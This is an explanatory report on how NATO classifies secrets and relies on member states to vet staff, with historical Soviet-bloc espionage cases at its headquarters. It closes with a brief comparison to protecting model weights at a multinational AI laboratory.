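# Espionage and security vetting inside NATO, and what they show for a multinational AI laboratory

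## What NATO's secrets are and who decides who may see them

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance that twelve states founded in 1949 and that now has 32 members in Europe and North America. Its members plan their defence together, which requires them to share secrets such as war plans, intelligence reports and the weak points of their own forces. People of every member nationality work with this material. Some are at the political headquarters in Brussels, where the members' ambassadors meet as the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body. Others are at the military headquarters, SHAPE (Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe), at Mons in southern Belgium. Many more work in their own countries' ministries and regiments.

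Governments vet people before letting them see classified papers, investigating their past and present circumstances to decide whether to trust them. NATO has no vetting service of its own. Each member state vets its own nationals, and the other members accept the result.

### The four grades

Under NATO's policy on its non-classified papers (NATO, 2002), NATO information is everything that circulates inside the alliance, whether a NATO body wrote it or a member state or an outsider supplied it. Information that is harmless but not public is marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED. The four grades of classified information, from lowest to highest, are NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET.

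A paper's grade depends on the harm that a leak would do. Leaking a Restricted paper would be detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness. A leak would cause damage to the alliance if the paper is Confidential, grave damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Cosmic Top Secret. Grading is a matter of judgement, so two officials could well grade the same paper differently.

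An early set of NATO security regulations, which the American signals-intelligence agency, the NSA, has published, introduced the word "Cosmic" purely as a security warning. Officials were to stamp it on certain sensitive papers in addition to the ordinary classification. Today it survives only in the name of the top grade.

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), which sets the binding rules on who may handle classified material, requires a clearance to read papers marked Confidential or higher, but not Restricted ones. To read a Restricted paper, a person needs a reason to see it, a briefing on how to protect it and a signed acknowledgement of that duty. For Confidential papers and above, a government must also have investigated the person and decided in their favour.

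### Clearance, need-to-know and originator control

Suppose the International Staff, the civilian staff at NATO's Brussels headquarters, hires a British civil servant as an analyst. One of the papers in her new office is a NATO SECRET assessment of threats to cables under the North Sea, and two of its paragraphs come from Norwegian intelligence. The analyst and the paper are invented, but the rules that would govern them are real.

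She first needs a personnel security clearance, a state's formal decision that a named person may see classified information up to a stated level. Britain has to grant it as her parent state, meaning the state whose national she is. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) covers her situation, because it allows Britain to consider vetting British nationals who work directly for an international organisation and have a confirmed need to see its information at Confidential or above. The investigators review a questionnaire she fills in, check her identity and search police and security records.

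If the answer is yes, Brussels receives a clearance confirmation. NATO's template for it fits on one page, with spaces for her name, date and place of birth, nationality, the government that cleared her, the highest grade she may see, the confirmation's expiry date and any remarks. It has no space for what the investigators found, which doubts they had or how they settled them. The British process is just as simple. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the main government provider of clearances, takes NATO requests through an online portal. According to UKSV's *International Personnel Security Clearances*, a sponsor who also wants a Cosmic Top Secret certificate has to send a separate email.

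A Secret clearance sets the highest classification the analyst may read, but within that limit she may see only what her job requires, a rule called need-to-know. She may read the cable assessment if she works on energy infrastructure, but not if she works on air defence in the Balkans, even though her clearance is high enough. NATO makes her managers responsible for applying this rule, reasoning that they know best what a post involves.

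Need-to-know matters most when vetting has failed. If investigators have cleared an analyst who works for a hostile service, the loss is limited only by which documents she can get. That limit depends on how well managers and computer systems enforce it. In an office where colleagues share freely, an inquisitive person can learn a great deal without breaking into anything.

Originator control protects the two Norwegian paragraphs. It is the right of the state that supplied information to decide who else receives it. The International Staff may not pass the paragraphs to a government outside NATO or lower their grade without Norway's consent. States share more readily when they keep this right. But it works only on people who obey rules, so it does not stop an insider, a person with authorised access who misuses it, from photographing the page. Norway's real protection against such a person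 is its earlier decision about what to put into a NATO paper.

Of the three devices, only clearance is meant to establish whether the analyst herself is trustworthy, and it is the only one that NATO leaves entirely to her own government.

### Who does what

Of the four bodies that share the work, the national security authority in each member state is the one that grants, refuses and withdraws clearances for NATO purposes. NATO's early regulations required every member to set up such an authority. Under the present directive, it investigates its country's nationals and renews their clearances. If it later suspends or revokes a clearance, it warns everyone who received confirmation of it.

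The employing NATO body, in this case the International Staff, decides which posts require a clearance and authorises the analyst's access to particular information. It must also watch for and report concerns about her after the clearance is granted, which security officials call aftercare. If her managers notice unexplained money, or an interest in papers unrelated to her job, they must report it to the authority in London that cleared her. The International Staff can keep papers from her, but only London can withdraw her clearance.

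The NATO Office of Security coordinates the rules across the alliance and protects the Brussels headquarters. It also inspects how member states and NATO bodies look after NATO information, but these inspections examine systems and do not reopen individuals' files. A 2025 vacancy notice, *Chief, Pass Office*, describes the Office in unusual detail. It lists the director's own staff, a branch for security policy and oversight, a branch for protective security and emergencies, a branch for security intelligence and a unit of bodyguards for the Secretary General, NATO's top official, but no branch for vetting. The protective branch covers guards, passes, fire safety and staff awareness.

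The Office is one half of the Joint Intelligence and Security Division, one of six divisions in NATO's International Staff. The other half produces intelligence for the alliance's leaders. NATO's *International Staff officials* lists Scott W. Bray, the Assistant Secretary General for Intelligence and Security, as the division's head as of March 2026. He has a deputy for each half, and the deputy for security is also the director of the Office. Galen Nace held that post when he recently visited the NATO CI COE, a counter-intelligence training centre. The Swedish Ministry of Defence's *NATO appoints Lena Persson Herlitz Deputy Assistant Secretary General Intelligence* (2025) announced that a Swedish major general would become the deputy for intelligence after the summer of 2026. The Office is therefore in the same division as people who handle some of the alliance's best intelligence, but this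 gives it no access to the members' own police and security files.

The rules come from the Security Committee, in which every member state has a seat. It approves the detailed directives, including the one on personnel, and advises the North Atlantic Council on the security policy above them. According to NATO's *Security Committee*, its members represent the national security authorities, and the director of the NATO Office of Security chairs it. The committee meets at the level of principals at least twice a year and reports to the Council at least once a year. The authorities that grant clearances therefore also write the standards for granting them. This arrangement has a good reason behind it, because they know the work best, but they also have little incentive to write a rule that would let outsiders examine their decisions.

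An arrest in July 2026 shows how responsibility for vetting, noticing suspicious behaviour and making arrests can be split between a member state, a NATO headquarters and the host country. Canada's security service and national police had vetted a Canadian intern at SHAPE, according to The Brussels Times' *Intern caught spying at NATO in Belgium*, and the headquarters' own security staff became suspicious of her behaviour. They alerted Belgian military intelligence, and Belgian prosecutors then opened the investigation that led to her arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026). She is a suspect and has not been convicted.

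### Why NATO does not vet

Many Americans who hold clearances do not realise that NATO conducts no background investigations, according to *Why NATO Security Clearances Are Out of This World* (2019), an article on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The article describes NATO as delegating the task to its members, which is slightly misleading because the members never handed the task to NATO.

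The personnel directive does not explain why, but its requirements make two reasons fairly clear. The first is that investigating the British analyst requires criminal records and security service records, and the latter are among a state's most closely guarded papers. They can reveal who informs for the service, whom it is watching and what it knows about foreign spies, some of whom may work for its allies. No government will open such files to a common office with staff from 31 other countries.

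The directive works around the problem by leaving each file where it is. When the analyst's clearance comes up for renewal, NATO allows Britain to ask Belgium, which hosts the headquarters, to search Belgian records, and any other member state where she has lived can do the same. The International Staff adds its own record of her conduct. All of this information goes to London, which sends back a decision.

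Even without the files, a common service could interview the analyst, look at her finances and talk to her former colleagues, and so give the allies a second opinion on people whom their governments had already cleared. That opinion would be weaker than it sounds, because the service would have to ask for records from the same national services whose judgement it was meant to check. Somebody would also have to vet its staff, and NATO currently relies on national authorities for that. The notice for the chief of the pass office and NATO's 2026 advertisement for a team leader among the armed guards at headquarters both make the appointment depend on a clearance from the candidate's own national authorities. Rejecting someone would also be politically difficult, because it would in effect tell a member government that its vetting was poor.

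The other reason is punishment, since NATO has no criminal code and no courts. When the analyst signs for her duties, she acknowledges the penalties under her own country's laws for letting classified information reach unauthorized people. The 1972 edition of NATO's security policy already required officials to brief people on the consequences under their own nation's law before letting them see Cosmic Top Secret material.

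NATO spells out the logic in its rule for citizens of non-member countries who serve in a member state's armed forces or government. They may see NATO information only if, among other conditions, the state that employs them has enough control and jurisdiction over them to take legal action if they mishandle it. The state that vouches for a person should therefore be able to punish that person. A host country can also prosecute crimes committed on its soil, as Belgium has set out to do with the Canadian intern. But a British official with access to NATO papers in London would answer only to British courts.

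Both reasons are strong, but they mean that Norway lets the analyst read its intelligence on the strength of a British form, without seeing how thoroughly the British investigated and without a vote on the outcome. The form also covers only people who go through vetting. For heads of government, ministers, members of parliament and judges, national law decides whether they need a clearance at all. This gap would matter little if governments were always reliable, but some observers doubt that they are. CEPA's *NATO the Frenemy Within* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, widens the idea of the insider threat to anyone out of line with the alliance's mission, including elements of some member states and their governments. That is much broader than espionage, and it too easily turns political disagreement into a security problem. But the commentary does raise a real difficulty,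 because a system in which each state certifies its own people has no good way to deal with a state that is itself a security risk.

Any institution that pools secrets and staff from several countries would face the same difficulty. Governments that founded an AI laboratory together would have to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so one dishonest employee with the right access could give away what the whole laboratory had built. If the founders followed NATO's example, each government would clear its own researchers and send the others a page with a name, a clearance level and a date. The other governments would have to decide how much to trust that page.

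## 1949 to 1955: a common rule book with national vetting

Within months of signing their treaty in April 1949, NATO's founders had to decide how far to trust one another's officials. They began with rules for handling documents rather than for vetting people. In December 1949 the Standing Group, a military body on which the United States, Britain and France sat, proposed a security system for the alliance, and the North Atlantic Council approved it on 6 January 1950. According to *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, a guide to papers in NATO's archives, members promised to keep whatever classification another member had given a document, protect the document, and show it to no other nation without the originator's consent. They also agreed not to use one another's secrets in non-military production. The chief of staff of each country signed, except in Iceland, which had none.

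Originator control is therefore as old as NATO's security system. Vetting took longer to settle because the Americans and the British disagreed about how to do it. In 1947 President Truman had set up a loyalty programme that screened all civilian federal employees and applicants. British officials thought the American methods severe and doubted that they worked. They preferred negative vetting, which meant checking a name against existing security files and clearing the person if the files held nothing bad. A secret communist whom the security service had never noticed would pass such a check. Positive vetting means investigating a person's background before clearing them. Because the two governments could not agree, NATO's early rules did not require positive vetting.

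### Doubts about France

The British and the Americans agreed that French security was poor. The French Communist Party had held ministries until 1947, and officials in London and Washington assumed that it still had members in sensitive posts. The *Report by the Committee on Security to the Executive Committee*, a tentative draft from the U.K.-U.S. Conference on Security of French Communications, concludes that the French government was "infiltrated with Communists and other disloyal or untrustworthy personnel". This was the private view of two allies about a third, and it is weak evidence of how many communists there were in the government.

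The conference was considering whether to approach the French about their codes and ciphers, and what Britain and the United States would gain or lose by doing so. The draft's mention of losses may refer to the two countries' own code-breaking, since allies could read weak French codes as easily as enemies could.

A paper from the files of USCIB, the United States Communications Intelligence Board, which coordinated American policy on codes, suggested that French, British and American officials together write minimum standards of code security for the whole alliance. They would make sure the French government could meet the standards before proposing them to anyone else. This was tactful because the French could tighten their own practice while helping to write the rules for others. The paper recommended working through a three-country group of officials that had existed since 1950 and was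 already applying much the same method to vetting.

### The surveys of Washington, London and Paris

In June 1951 the group agreed on common standards for protecting secrets, which all three governments accepted. In the autumn of 1952 its members visited Washington, London and Paris in turn to check how well each government was following them. British officials had argued beforehand that the Paris inquiry should cover the whole government, along with weapons research and supply, because looking only at the Ministry of Defence would be of little use. They had also expected to meet only in London and Paris, but accepted an American proposal to start in Washington to avoid further delay.

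The delegates included officials from the FBI, the CIA and the British Security Service. According to the Tripartite Security Working Group (1952), they inspected the FBI's filing system, toured aircraft factories, watched police dogs at work on a Royal Air Force station and heard a lecture on the French Communist Party. Their programmes list briefings, tours and films, but no re-examination of any individual's clearance. The delegates were judging how each system was supposed to work, which is easier to show a visitor than whether the system had cleared the right people.

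Each pair of delegations then wrote a criticism of the third country. The French and the Americans thought that the British relied too much on checking names against files. Britain had by then introduced positive vetting, but only for people who knew all or an important part of a plan or project vital to national defence. Each of them filled in a questionnaire and named two referees. The department wrote to the referees and studied the person's official record, but sent someone to make enquiries in only a minority of cases. The French and the Americans wanted positive vetting for nearly everyone who saw Top Secret papers.

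The British and the French thought American screening was too comprehensive. They warned that if officials investigated everyone, the most important cases might not get enough attention. This objection is reasonable, and it applies to any system that spreads a limited number of investigators over a large workforce.

France had the most basic gap, because no French law allowed the government to dismiss an officer, a civil servant or a state employee for political opinions. In January 1952 the prime minister had told ministers to use whatever existing rules they could against subversive staff, and to move the rest out of positions of trust. The armed forces' security service gave an opinion on each person, but the minister concerned decided. If the minister chose to act, a French communist could therefore lose access to secrets but keep a government job. The American delegates doubted that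 all ministries applied the same standard.

### How the wish for secrets changed national systems

Neither the surveys nor NATO membership could force a government to change its vetting. The delegations promised only to re-examine the points the others had raised and to discuss them at the next meeting. Governments changed their vetting when they stood to gain or lose access to secrets.

Britain is the clearest case of an ally's pressure changing national vetting. In May 1951 two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union, which badly damaged the claim that British methods were good enough. American officials made it clear that Britain would need positive vetting, which included enquiries into a person's character and private life, if it expected to receive information about nuclear weapons. The British government gave way in 1952, although it admitted that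 such enquiries were foreign to its traditions. NATO's rules had little to do with the change.

France also tightened its security in 1952. The government created a permanent interministerial commission on security, ordered every ministry to appoint a security officer, and issued common rules for all the ministries. Under these rules, the armed forces' security service would investigate anyone a civilian ministry wanted to give access to defence secrets. In July a decree extended the parts of the penal code on crimes against the external security of the state to cover crimes against NATO countries. This gave allies some assurance that a French court could punish an official who sold their secrets. The British and American delegates reported considerable progress but noted that the civilian ministries had yet to put the new vetting programme into effect.

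The group also recommended that the three governments use their representatives on the Standing Group, where no other member had a seat, to try to extend their standards to the rest of the alliance. The other eleven members would then receive a scheme that the three had already tested on one another.

### The 1955 policy

NATO issued revised security regulations in April 1952. The Council then set up the Security Committee and a Security Bureau, the forerunner of today's NATO Office of Security. J. Brunet, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, became the Bureau's first head in April 1953. In June the Council allowed the Bureau to examine how staff in international civil agencies handled all NATO papers, but in member states' civil agencies it could examine only the system for papers marked "Cosmic".

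In December 1954 the Security Committee received proposals from the Standing Group's security experts for a much larger revision. A paper to the committee urged it to move quickly because a proposed agreement on sharing atomic information was waiting for the new rules. Nuclear secrets had also helped to change Britain's mind about vetting. The committee met for five days in January 1955, the Council adopted the policy on 2 March, and it took effect a month later under the reference C-M(55)15.

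The policy consisted of three texts. The first was the 1950 agreement, which members used until they rewrote it in the 1990s. The second gave detailed procedures for handling NATO's papers. The third, "Basic Principles and Minimum Standards of Security", was new and much broader, covering how each state should organise the protection of all its sensitive information, including secrets it never intended to share with NATO.

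The Council also limited the word "Cosmic" to Top Secret papers and told members to mark lower grades "NATO" instead. In the 1972 edition, the "NATO" marking means that a document belongs to NATO and, if classified, may leave the alliance only under set conditions.

Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of government secrecy, finds five principles in the policy, working mainly from versions that NATO had released from its archives:

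- Breadth means that the rules apply to every part of a government and to every kind of sensitive information.
- Depth means that officials protect even material of little importance, such as papers graded Restricted.
- Centralisation requires each state to have one strong organisation in charge of security, while the Security Bureau coordinates the whole from NATO headquarters.
- Controlled distribution combines need-to-know with originator control.
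- Personnel controls require a background investigation before clearance and make supervisors report worrying behaviour afterwards.

The personnel rules required a person to show "unquestioned loyalty", and a character, habits and associates that cast no doubt on their trustworthiness. The American, British and French delegates had used almost the same words in 1952, so the standard probably came from them. A reasonable doubt was enough to withdraw a clearance. The United States had adopted a similar test for dismissing federal employees in 1951, replacing a rule that required reasonable grounds for believing that the person was disloyal. Under the new test, an employee could lose a post because of an unresolved suspicion.

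Roberts thinks the policy leans too far towards secrecy. He traces this to the period when officials wrote it, when American military planners led the work and Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists in the US Army. His account is least detailed on vetting, because the detailed criteria seem to have been in a confidential 1961 supplement that NATO still withheld when he wrote.

Several governments made similar complaints at the time. Denmark objected that an alliance should not set rules for information that was not its own, and Italy warned of constitutional difficulties. Norway wanted to abolish the Restricted grade because it thought the grade's vague definition might cause confusion. It withdrew the proposal when other delegations opposed it. Denmark revived the idea in 1957, also without success.

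The case for breadth, which means applying the rules to national as well as NATO papers, is stronger than the case for depth, which means applying them to minor material. The same official often handles both national and NATO papers, and an ally with a careless ministry is a danger whichever it is handling. But a country that has to protect large amounts of trivial material will have less attention left for the papers that matter.

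### What the members gave up and what they kept

The members agreed to meet common minimum standards, but each continued to investigate its own people. When the Council adopted the policy, it recorded that one paragraph on the Security Bureau did not give the Bureau "an executive or other authority within national systems". This addressed Canada's concern that the Bureau might come to shape national policy.

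The Bureau could still visit, within limits the members had agreed. In October 1956 the Security Committee accepted a plan from the Bureau's new head to divide the inspections. National authorities would inspect the smaller registries (the offices that record and store classified papers) and send the Bureau their results. The Bureau would visit each country's main registry about once every two years. From 1958 it could also ask a government to arrange a visit to a factory that held NATO secrets.

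Small members gave up the freedom to protect their own secrets as loosely as they liked, and accepted standards that three larger allies had largely written. France came under pressure to weaken its tradition that public servants should not lose their jobs over their political opinions. The United States and Britain gave up any prospect of checking French officials themselves, despite what they had written privately about France. They kept the right to withhold information, which allies have used against one another many times since. In return, every government kept its own files and made the final decision on its own nationals.

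A common vetting service was the obvious alternative, but NATO's guide to the Security Committee's work up to 1958 mentions no proposal for one, and the idea seems to have failed without a vote. It clearly had little chance. In October 1952, experts from twelve countries met in Paris to discuss cooperation against communist subversion. They agreed to exchange general information about hostile methods and to leave most actual cases to the governments directly concerned. They rejected a permanent subcommittee of experts to handle daily business, and they thought it too early to consider even a small secretariat with specialists from the national services. Governments unwilling to lend a few specialists to a shared office were very unlikely to let one investigate their officials.

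Such a service would also have needed agreement on whom to reject, which the three leading members did not have in 1952. The Americans were screening their entire civil service, the British were looking closely at a few key people, and the French could not legally dismiss anyone for being a communist. If the service had judged someone a security risk, the consequences would have differed from country to country.

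NATO's own International Staff would have been the easiest place to start, because they already worked for the alliance rather than for a government. The Security Committee began to examine their clearances in 1954. By 1958 it had simplified the procedure for certifying those clearances and issued instructions for withdrawing them.

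## Soviet-bloc spies at NATO headquarters, 1956 to 1993

Hugh Hambleton, a Canadian economist, joined the economics and finance division at NATO headquarters about a year after the 1955 policy took effect. The headquarters was then in Paris and moved to Brussels in 1967. Hambleton gave NATO papers to the Soviet Union until 1961 and was convicted more than twenty years after he joined.

Four other members of the headquarters staff became well-known espionage cases: the French press official Georges Pâques, the Turkish financial controller Nahit Imre, the West German secretary Ursel Lorenzen and the West German economist Rainer Rupp. Courts convicted Hambleton, Pâques and Rupp. Lorenzen fled to East Germany. Turkey tried Imre in secret, and this report treats him as a suspect. Canada, France and Turkey were each responsible, as the parent state, for the clearance of one of the five, and West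 Germany for two.

### Hugh Hambleton

NATO's economists were useful targets for foreign intelligence services because they studied what each member could afford to spend on its forces, which brought them close to military planning. When Hambleton stood trial in London in 1982, prosecutors told the court he had admitted handing over as many as 300 photographs of secret documents in four years.

The prosecution also alleged that he had been in contact with Soviet intelligence for nearly 30 years, mainly in Quebec and Paris, according to The Boston Globe's *Canadian Faces British Spy Charge* (1982). That would mean the contact began in the early 1950s, before he had a NATO job. If the prosecution was right, Canada was responsible for clearing a man who already knew his Soviet handlers.

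In 1957, while Hambleton was photographing papers, NATO's Security Committee commissioned a study of hidden microphones and worked on a security training film. It also worried about the growing piles of classified paper in national registries. These concerns were sensible, but acting on them would not have hindered Hambleton, an economist with a security clearance.

Canadian police seized sophisticated spying equipment from Hambleton in 1979, 18 years after he left NATO. He admitted to journalists that he had passed information to the Soviet Union, but the Canadian government saw no ground for prosecuting him, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Canadian professor had admitted spying*. When he travelled to Britain in June 1982, police arrested him under the Official Secrets Act for what he had done at NATO. Officials in London probably knew who he was when he arrived, because the prime minister's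 office had started a file on him two years earlier. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue lists the file as *Security (Case of Professor Hugh Hambleton, Canadian citizen and self-confessed Soviet spy)* (2012).

Hambleton's lawyers argued that he had been a double agent for Canada and France (Johnson, 1982, *Spy Suspect Said to Be Double Agent*). He said that a Frenchman and a Canadian had directed him and that the papers he took had been doctored to mislead Moscow. He abandoned the story during the trial and changed his plea, according to Time's *Likely Story*. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

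Canada had been responsible for Hambleton's clearance but did not punish him. He went to prison only because he visited an ally that was willing to prosecute him.

### Georges Pâques

Pâques began passing information to the Soviets in 1944, 18 years before he arrived at NATO. He was a hairdresser's son who had won a place at one of France's most selective colleges, and in 1943 he was working for the French authorities in Algiers. According to a 2024 study in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Contemporanea*, a communist doctor befriended him there and introduced him to the head of the Soviet mission. A Russian source instead credits the local Soviet intelligence chief. Pâques said he wanted to prevent another war, and French investigators never found evidence that he was paid.

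For the next 14 years he had few secrets to offer. He moved between ministries dealing with housing, health and culture, and met a Soviet officer about once a month outside a Paris metro station. He wrote some 200 character sketches of French politicians, soldiers and journalists, including private weaknesses that a blackmailer could use. In 1958 a former minister recommended him for the press service of the national defence secretariat, and in October 1962 he moved to NATO headquarters.

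France gave him a "Cosmic" clearance after what the study calls a rather superficial investigation. The vetters were mainly looking for communists and had little reason to refuse him. He was a practising Catholic who had stood for parliament for a Christian democratic party in 1951, and his open support for keeping Algeria French placed him well to the right in his colleagues' eyes.

He was careless. He carried documents out of the office at lunchtime and gave them to his handler, who copied them within a few hours. He refused to learn to use a copying device or to notice anyone following him. He also collected information from unsuspecting colleagues over good meals. By his own account, he gave the Soviet Union NATO's military plans for the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the positions of its radars in Turkey. Marcel Chalet, the French counter-intelligence officer who caught him, said he also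 passed on NATO's estimates of Soviet strength and a five-year forecast of the alliance's own equipment. Chalet thought the most serious loss was the information on how far the Soviet Union could go in Berlin before the West reacted.

The investigation began after Anatoly Golitsyn, a major in the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service), defected at the American embassy in Helsinki in December 1961. He had analysed documents from Western sources and, although he hadn't learned the sources' names, he could work out which office a paper came from, how high the source's clearance was and roughly when the source had taken up or left a post. He said that the KGB received so many NATO papers that it catalogued them under NATO's own reference numbers.

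President Kennedy sent de Gaulle a handwritten warning by courier because he did not trust official channels. The Americans let French officers question Golitsyn, but only about the penetration of French services and only with a CIA officer in the room.

One paper Golitsyn remembered was a study of psychological warfare that NATO's Standing Group had written for the French defence staff. French investigators narrowed the people who could have leaked it to about ten, then to three senior officers and Pâques. On 7 August 1963 Chalet ordered his men to follow Pâques. Three days later they watched him travel by train and bus to a village outside Paris, where a Soviet diplomat was driving slowly through the streets. A police car on its way to a domestic dispute frightened the diplomat off before the two could meet.

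Chalet arrested Pâques two days later and obtained a 14-page written confession. Searches of his home found nothing incriminating, so without the confession the prosecutors would probably have had no case. The court sentenced Pâques to life in prison in July 1964. De Gaulle later reduced the sentence to 20 years, and President Pompidou released him in 1970.

According to the Independent's *Obituary*, Pâques was caught while giving information to his controller, which does not fit the failed meeting in the village. In a newspaper report from Paris, Cook credited a different Soviet source, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, with exposing him. The Golitsyn account is more convincing because it identifies the document that led investigators to Pâques.

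Pâques joined NATO ten months after Golitsyn began to talk. The allies already knew that someone in the French defence establishment was leaking NATO papers, but France still moved him closer to where those papers originated.

### Nahit Imre and the autumn of 1968

Imre was the chief financial controller at NATO headquarters in Brussels. *Philby May Be Behind Big Spy Ring in N.A.T.O* (Downton, 1968) repeats Turkish press reports that he was caught photographing documents in his office on 12 September 1968. NATO handed him to the Turkish authorities, who took him to Ankara nine days later and questioned him for a month on suspicion of spying for the Soviet Union. Turkish officials announced that a military court would try him in secret.

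The report is specific about dates and Imre's post, but its headline claim, that the British traitor Kim Philby was organising the network from Moscow, is a guess by unnamed Turkish and Greek officers. Alarm about spying was also high that autumn, and journalists were looking for connections between cases. Time reported that a West German admiral suspected of photographing NATO documents had died mysteriously, and that four other West Germans in government or defence work had killed themselves.

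Imre's case shows how the parent state can take control of an investigation. The alleged offence took place in a NATO office in Belgium, but Turkey removed the suspect, questioned him and planned his trial. Although Turkey kept its allies informed about the interrogation, an ally that wanted to know how Imre had received his clearance would have had to rely on what Turkey chose to disclose.

### Ursel Lorenzen

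NATO never caught Lorenzen, who defected to East Germany. She had worked at the headquarters for 12 years, most recently as secretary to the British director of operations, according to MDWiki's *Ursel Lorenzen*. In early March 1979 she disappeared with her lover, Dieter Will, who managed the Hilton hotel at Brussels airport. East Germany's state news agency, ADN (1979), announced on 6 March that she had defected the day before. She soon appeared in East German broadcasts and compromised NATO war plans.

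ADN said she left because she was alarmed by Wintex-Cimex, a NATO exercise starting that day, which it said would rehearse a nuclear strike on the socialist countries. That is propaganda from a state that wanted to embarrass the alliance, and it cannot establish why she left or when she began to spy. East German intelligence was known for recruiting secretaries through romantic relationships. Will may have recruited her this way, but the available accounts do not prove it.

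As a secretary, Lorenzen saw most of what crossed her employer's desk, including material from the operations side of the headquarters. She later married Will, and they lived in East Germany, beyond the reach of Western courts, until September 1990.

### Rainer Rupp, "Topaz"

By the mid-1970s repeated spy scandals had hurt West Germany's reputation in the alliance. Fairhall's 1976 *Guardian* article, *N.A.T.O. learns to live with spies*, reported three in three weeks. They came soon after Günter Guillaume, a personal aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt, was found to be an East German intelligence officer. Italians could find this amusing, because the American secretary of state had been lecturing them about the danger of letting communists into government. In 1977 Rupp joined NATO's economics department.

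Rupp grew up in the Saarland, in West Germany, and studied in Mainz. The HVA, the foreign intelligence arm of East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, recruited him while he was a student. He had no secrets to give it, so the HVA had to wait while he took a job at a British bank in Brussels and then, in 1977, joined NATO. Jungle World's *Geheimdienstlich beraten* (1999) describes this path.

German prosecutors first gave a different history. According to The Independent's *Nato spy suspects held in Germany*, they said in 1993 that Rupp had left East Germany in 1968 and taken West German citizenship in order to infiltrate an important institution. If he had arrived from the East as an adult, vetters should have questioned him closely about his past. Later accounts of his life instead support the version in which he was a West German graduate with left-wing friends, which would have made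 him look like many others of his generation.

In an interview for The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world*, Rupp recalled that people knew about his left-wing youth but put it down to "youthful enthusiasm". A member of the Free Democrats, a liberal party, even invited him to stand for parliament. Rupp enjoys telling this story and may have embellished it, but it suggests that people knew about his past and assumed he had outgrown it. Most left-wing students did settle down, and a government that refused clearances to all of them would have turned away many loyal people.

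He testified at his trial that for more than a decade he carried sensitive papers out of NATO's Brussels headquarters, photographed them at home and passed the films to the Stasi (Los Angeles Times, *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany*, 1994). The Stasi forwarded the material, some of which carried NATO's highest marking, to Moscow. Prosecutors said that his British wife, Christine-Ann, had also supplied sensitive material through him.

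Rupp's most valuable material concerned defence planning. Such papers record which forces each member has promised, how soon they could fight and where they are weak. They would have been extremely useful to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, in a war, and could help it judge in peacetime whether NATO was preparing to attack.

Rupp's defenders point to this second use. In 1983 the United States was about to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. That November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Rupp's defenders argue that his reports from inside the headquarters helped convince the Warsaw Pact that no attack was coming.

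Rupp, Rehbaum and Eichner (2011) claim more broadly in *Militärspionage* that East German military espionage helped to prevent war. Rehbaum and Eichner are former officers of the service. A biography published by Eulenspiegel (2013) opens with a piece by Werner Großmann, the last head of the HVA, and has a chapter on 1983.

Part of this claim is plausible. Rupp was in a good position to know whether NATO was secretly preparing for war, and a report that it was not would have been accurate and useful. But the claim also requires that the report reached decision-makers in Moscow, that they believed it, and that they would have acted more dangerously without it. The main sources for all this are Rupp and the service that employed him.

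Pâques made a similar claim. He told investigators that he had prevented a third world war by urging moderation on his Soviet contacts during the Berlin crisis, and that Khrushchev had sent him a letter of thanks. The study in Nuova Antologia Militare treats this as a mixture of naivety and delusions of grandeur. Rupp's claim is stronger, because what he reported in 1983 could have calmed a nervous government. But it remains unproven, and even if it is true, the papers he passed would also have helped the Warsaw Pact defeat NATO if war had come.

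NATO might never have identified him if East Germany had survived. Protesters occupied the Stasi's Berlin headquarters in January 1990, and citizens' committees then oversaw the ministry's dismantling. Western investigators learned of an important source called "Topaz" and spent years looking for a spy ring before concluding that Topaz was one very productive agent. The decisive clues came from his East German controllers' files that reached the West, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case*. Police arrested the couple in 1993 while they were visiting Germany.

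In November 1994 a court in Düsseldorf convicted Rupp of treason and sentenced him to 12 years. Prosecutors called his case the worst espionage case in NATO's history. His wife served 22 months. Crawshaw reported that Germany's highest court later ruled that East German intelligence officers were no more criminal than their West German counterparts. This meant overturning the six-year sentence of Markus Wolf, the former HVA chief. Unlike Wolf, Rupp had betrayed his own state, West Germany. He moved to an open prison around the start of 1999 and left it in 2000.

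### The cases compared

| Person and post | State responsible for the clearance | First contact with the other side | How the case came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh Hambleton, economist, 1956–1961 | Canada | Early 1950s, on the prosecution's account | Canadian police seized spying equipment in 1979 | Guilty plea in London, 1982; ten years |
| Georges Pâques, press official, 1962–1963 | France | Algiers, 1943–1944 | A Soviet defector's clues, then surveillance | Life sentence, 1964; free in 1970 |
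| Nahit Imre, chief financial controller, until 1968 (suspect) | Turkey | Unknown | Allegedly caught photographing papers in his office | Turkey announced a secret military trial |
| Ursel Lorenzen, secretary, about 1967–1979 | West Germany | Unknown | She defected | In East Germany until 1990 |
| Rainer Rupp, economist, from 1977 | West Germany | As a student, before he joined NATO | East German files | Twelve years for treason, 1994; free in 2000 |

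### Why the clearances did not stop them

The simplest explanation is that vetting failed at entry. Pâques and Rupp were already working for the Soviet bloc when their governments cleared them for NATO, and the prosecution's account implies that Hambleton was too.

It is harder to say which of these cases a better investigation would have prevented. Pâques is the strongest candidate. A file search would have found no party membership, but people who had known him in Algiers might have told investigators about his communist doctor and his Soviet friends. Rupp's case is more discouraging because the warning sign, his past as a left-wing student, was visible and very common. A more thorough investigation would have confirmed that past without establishing whether his views had changed.

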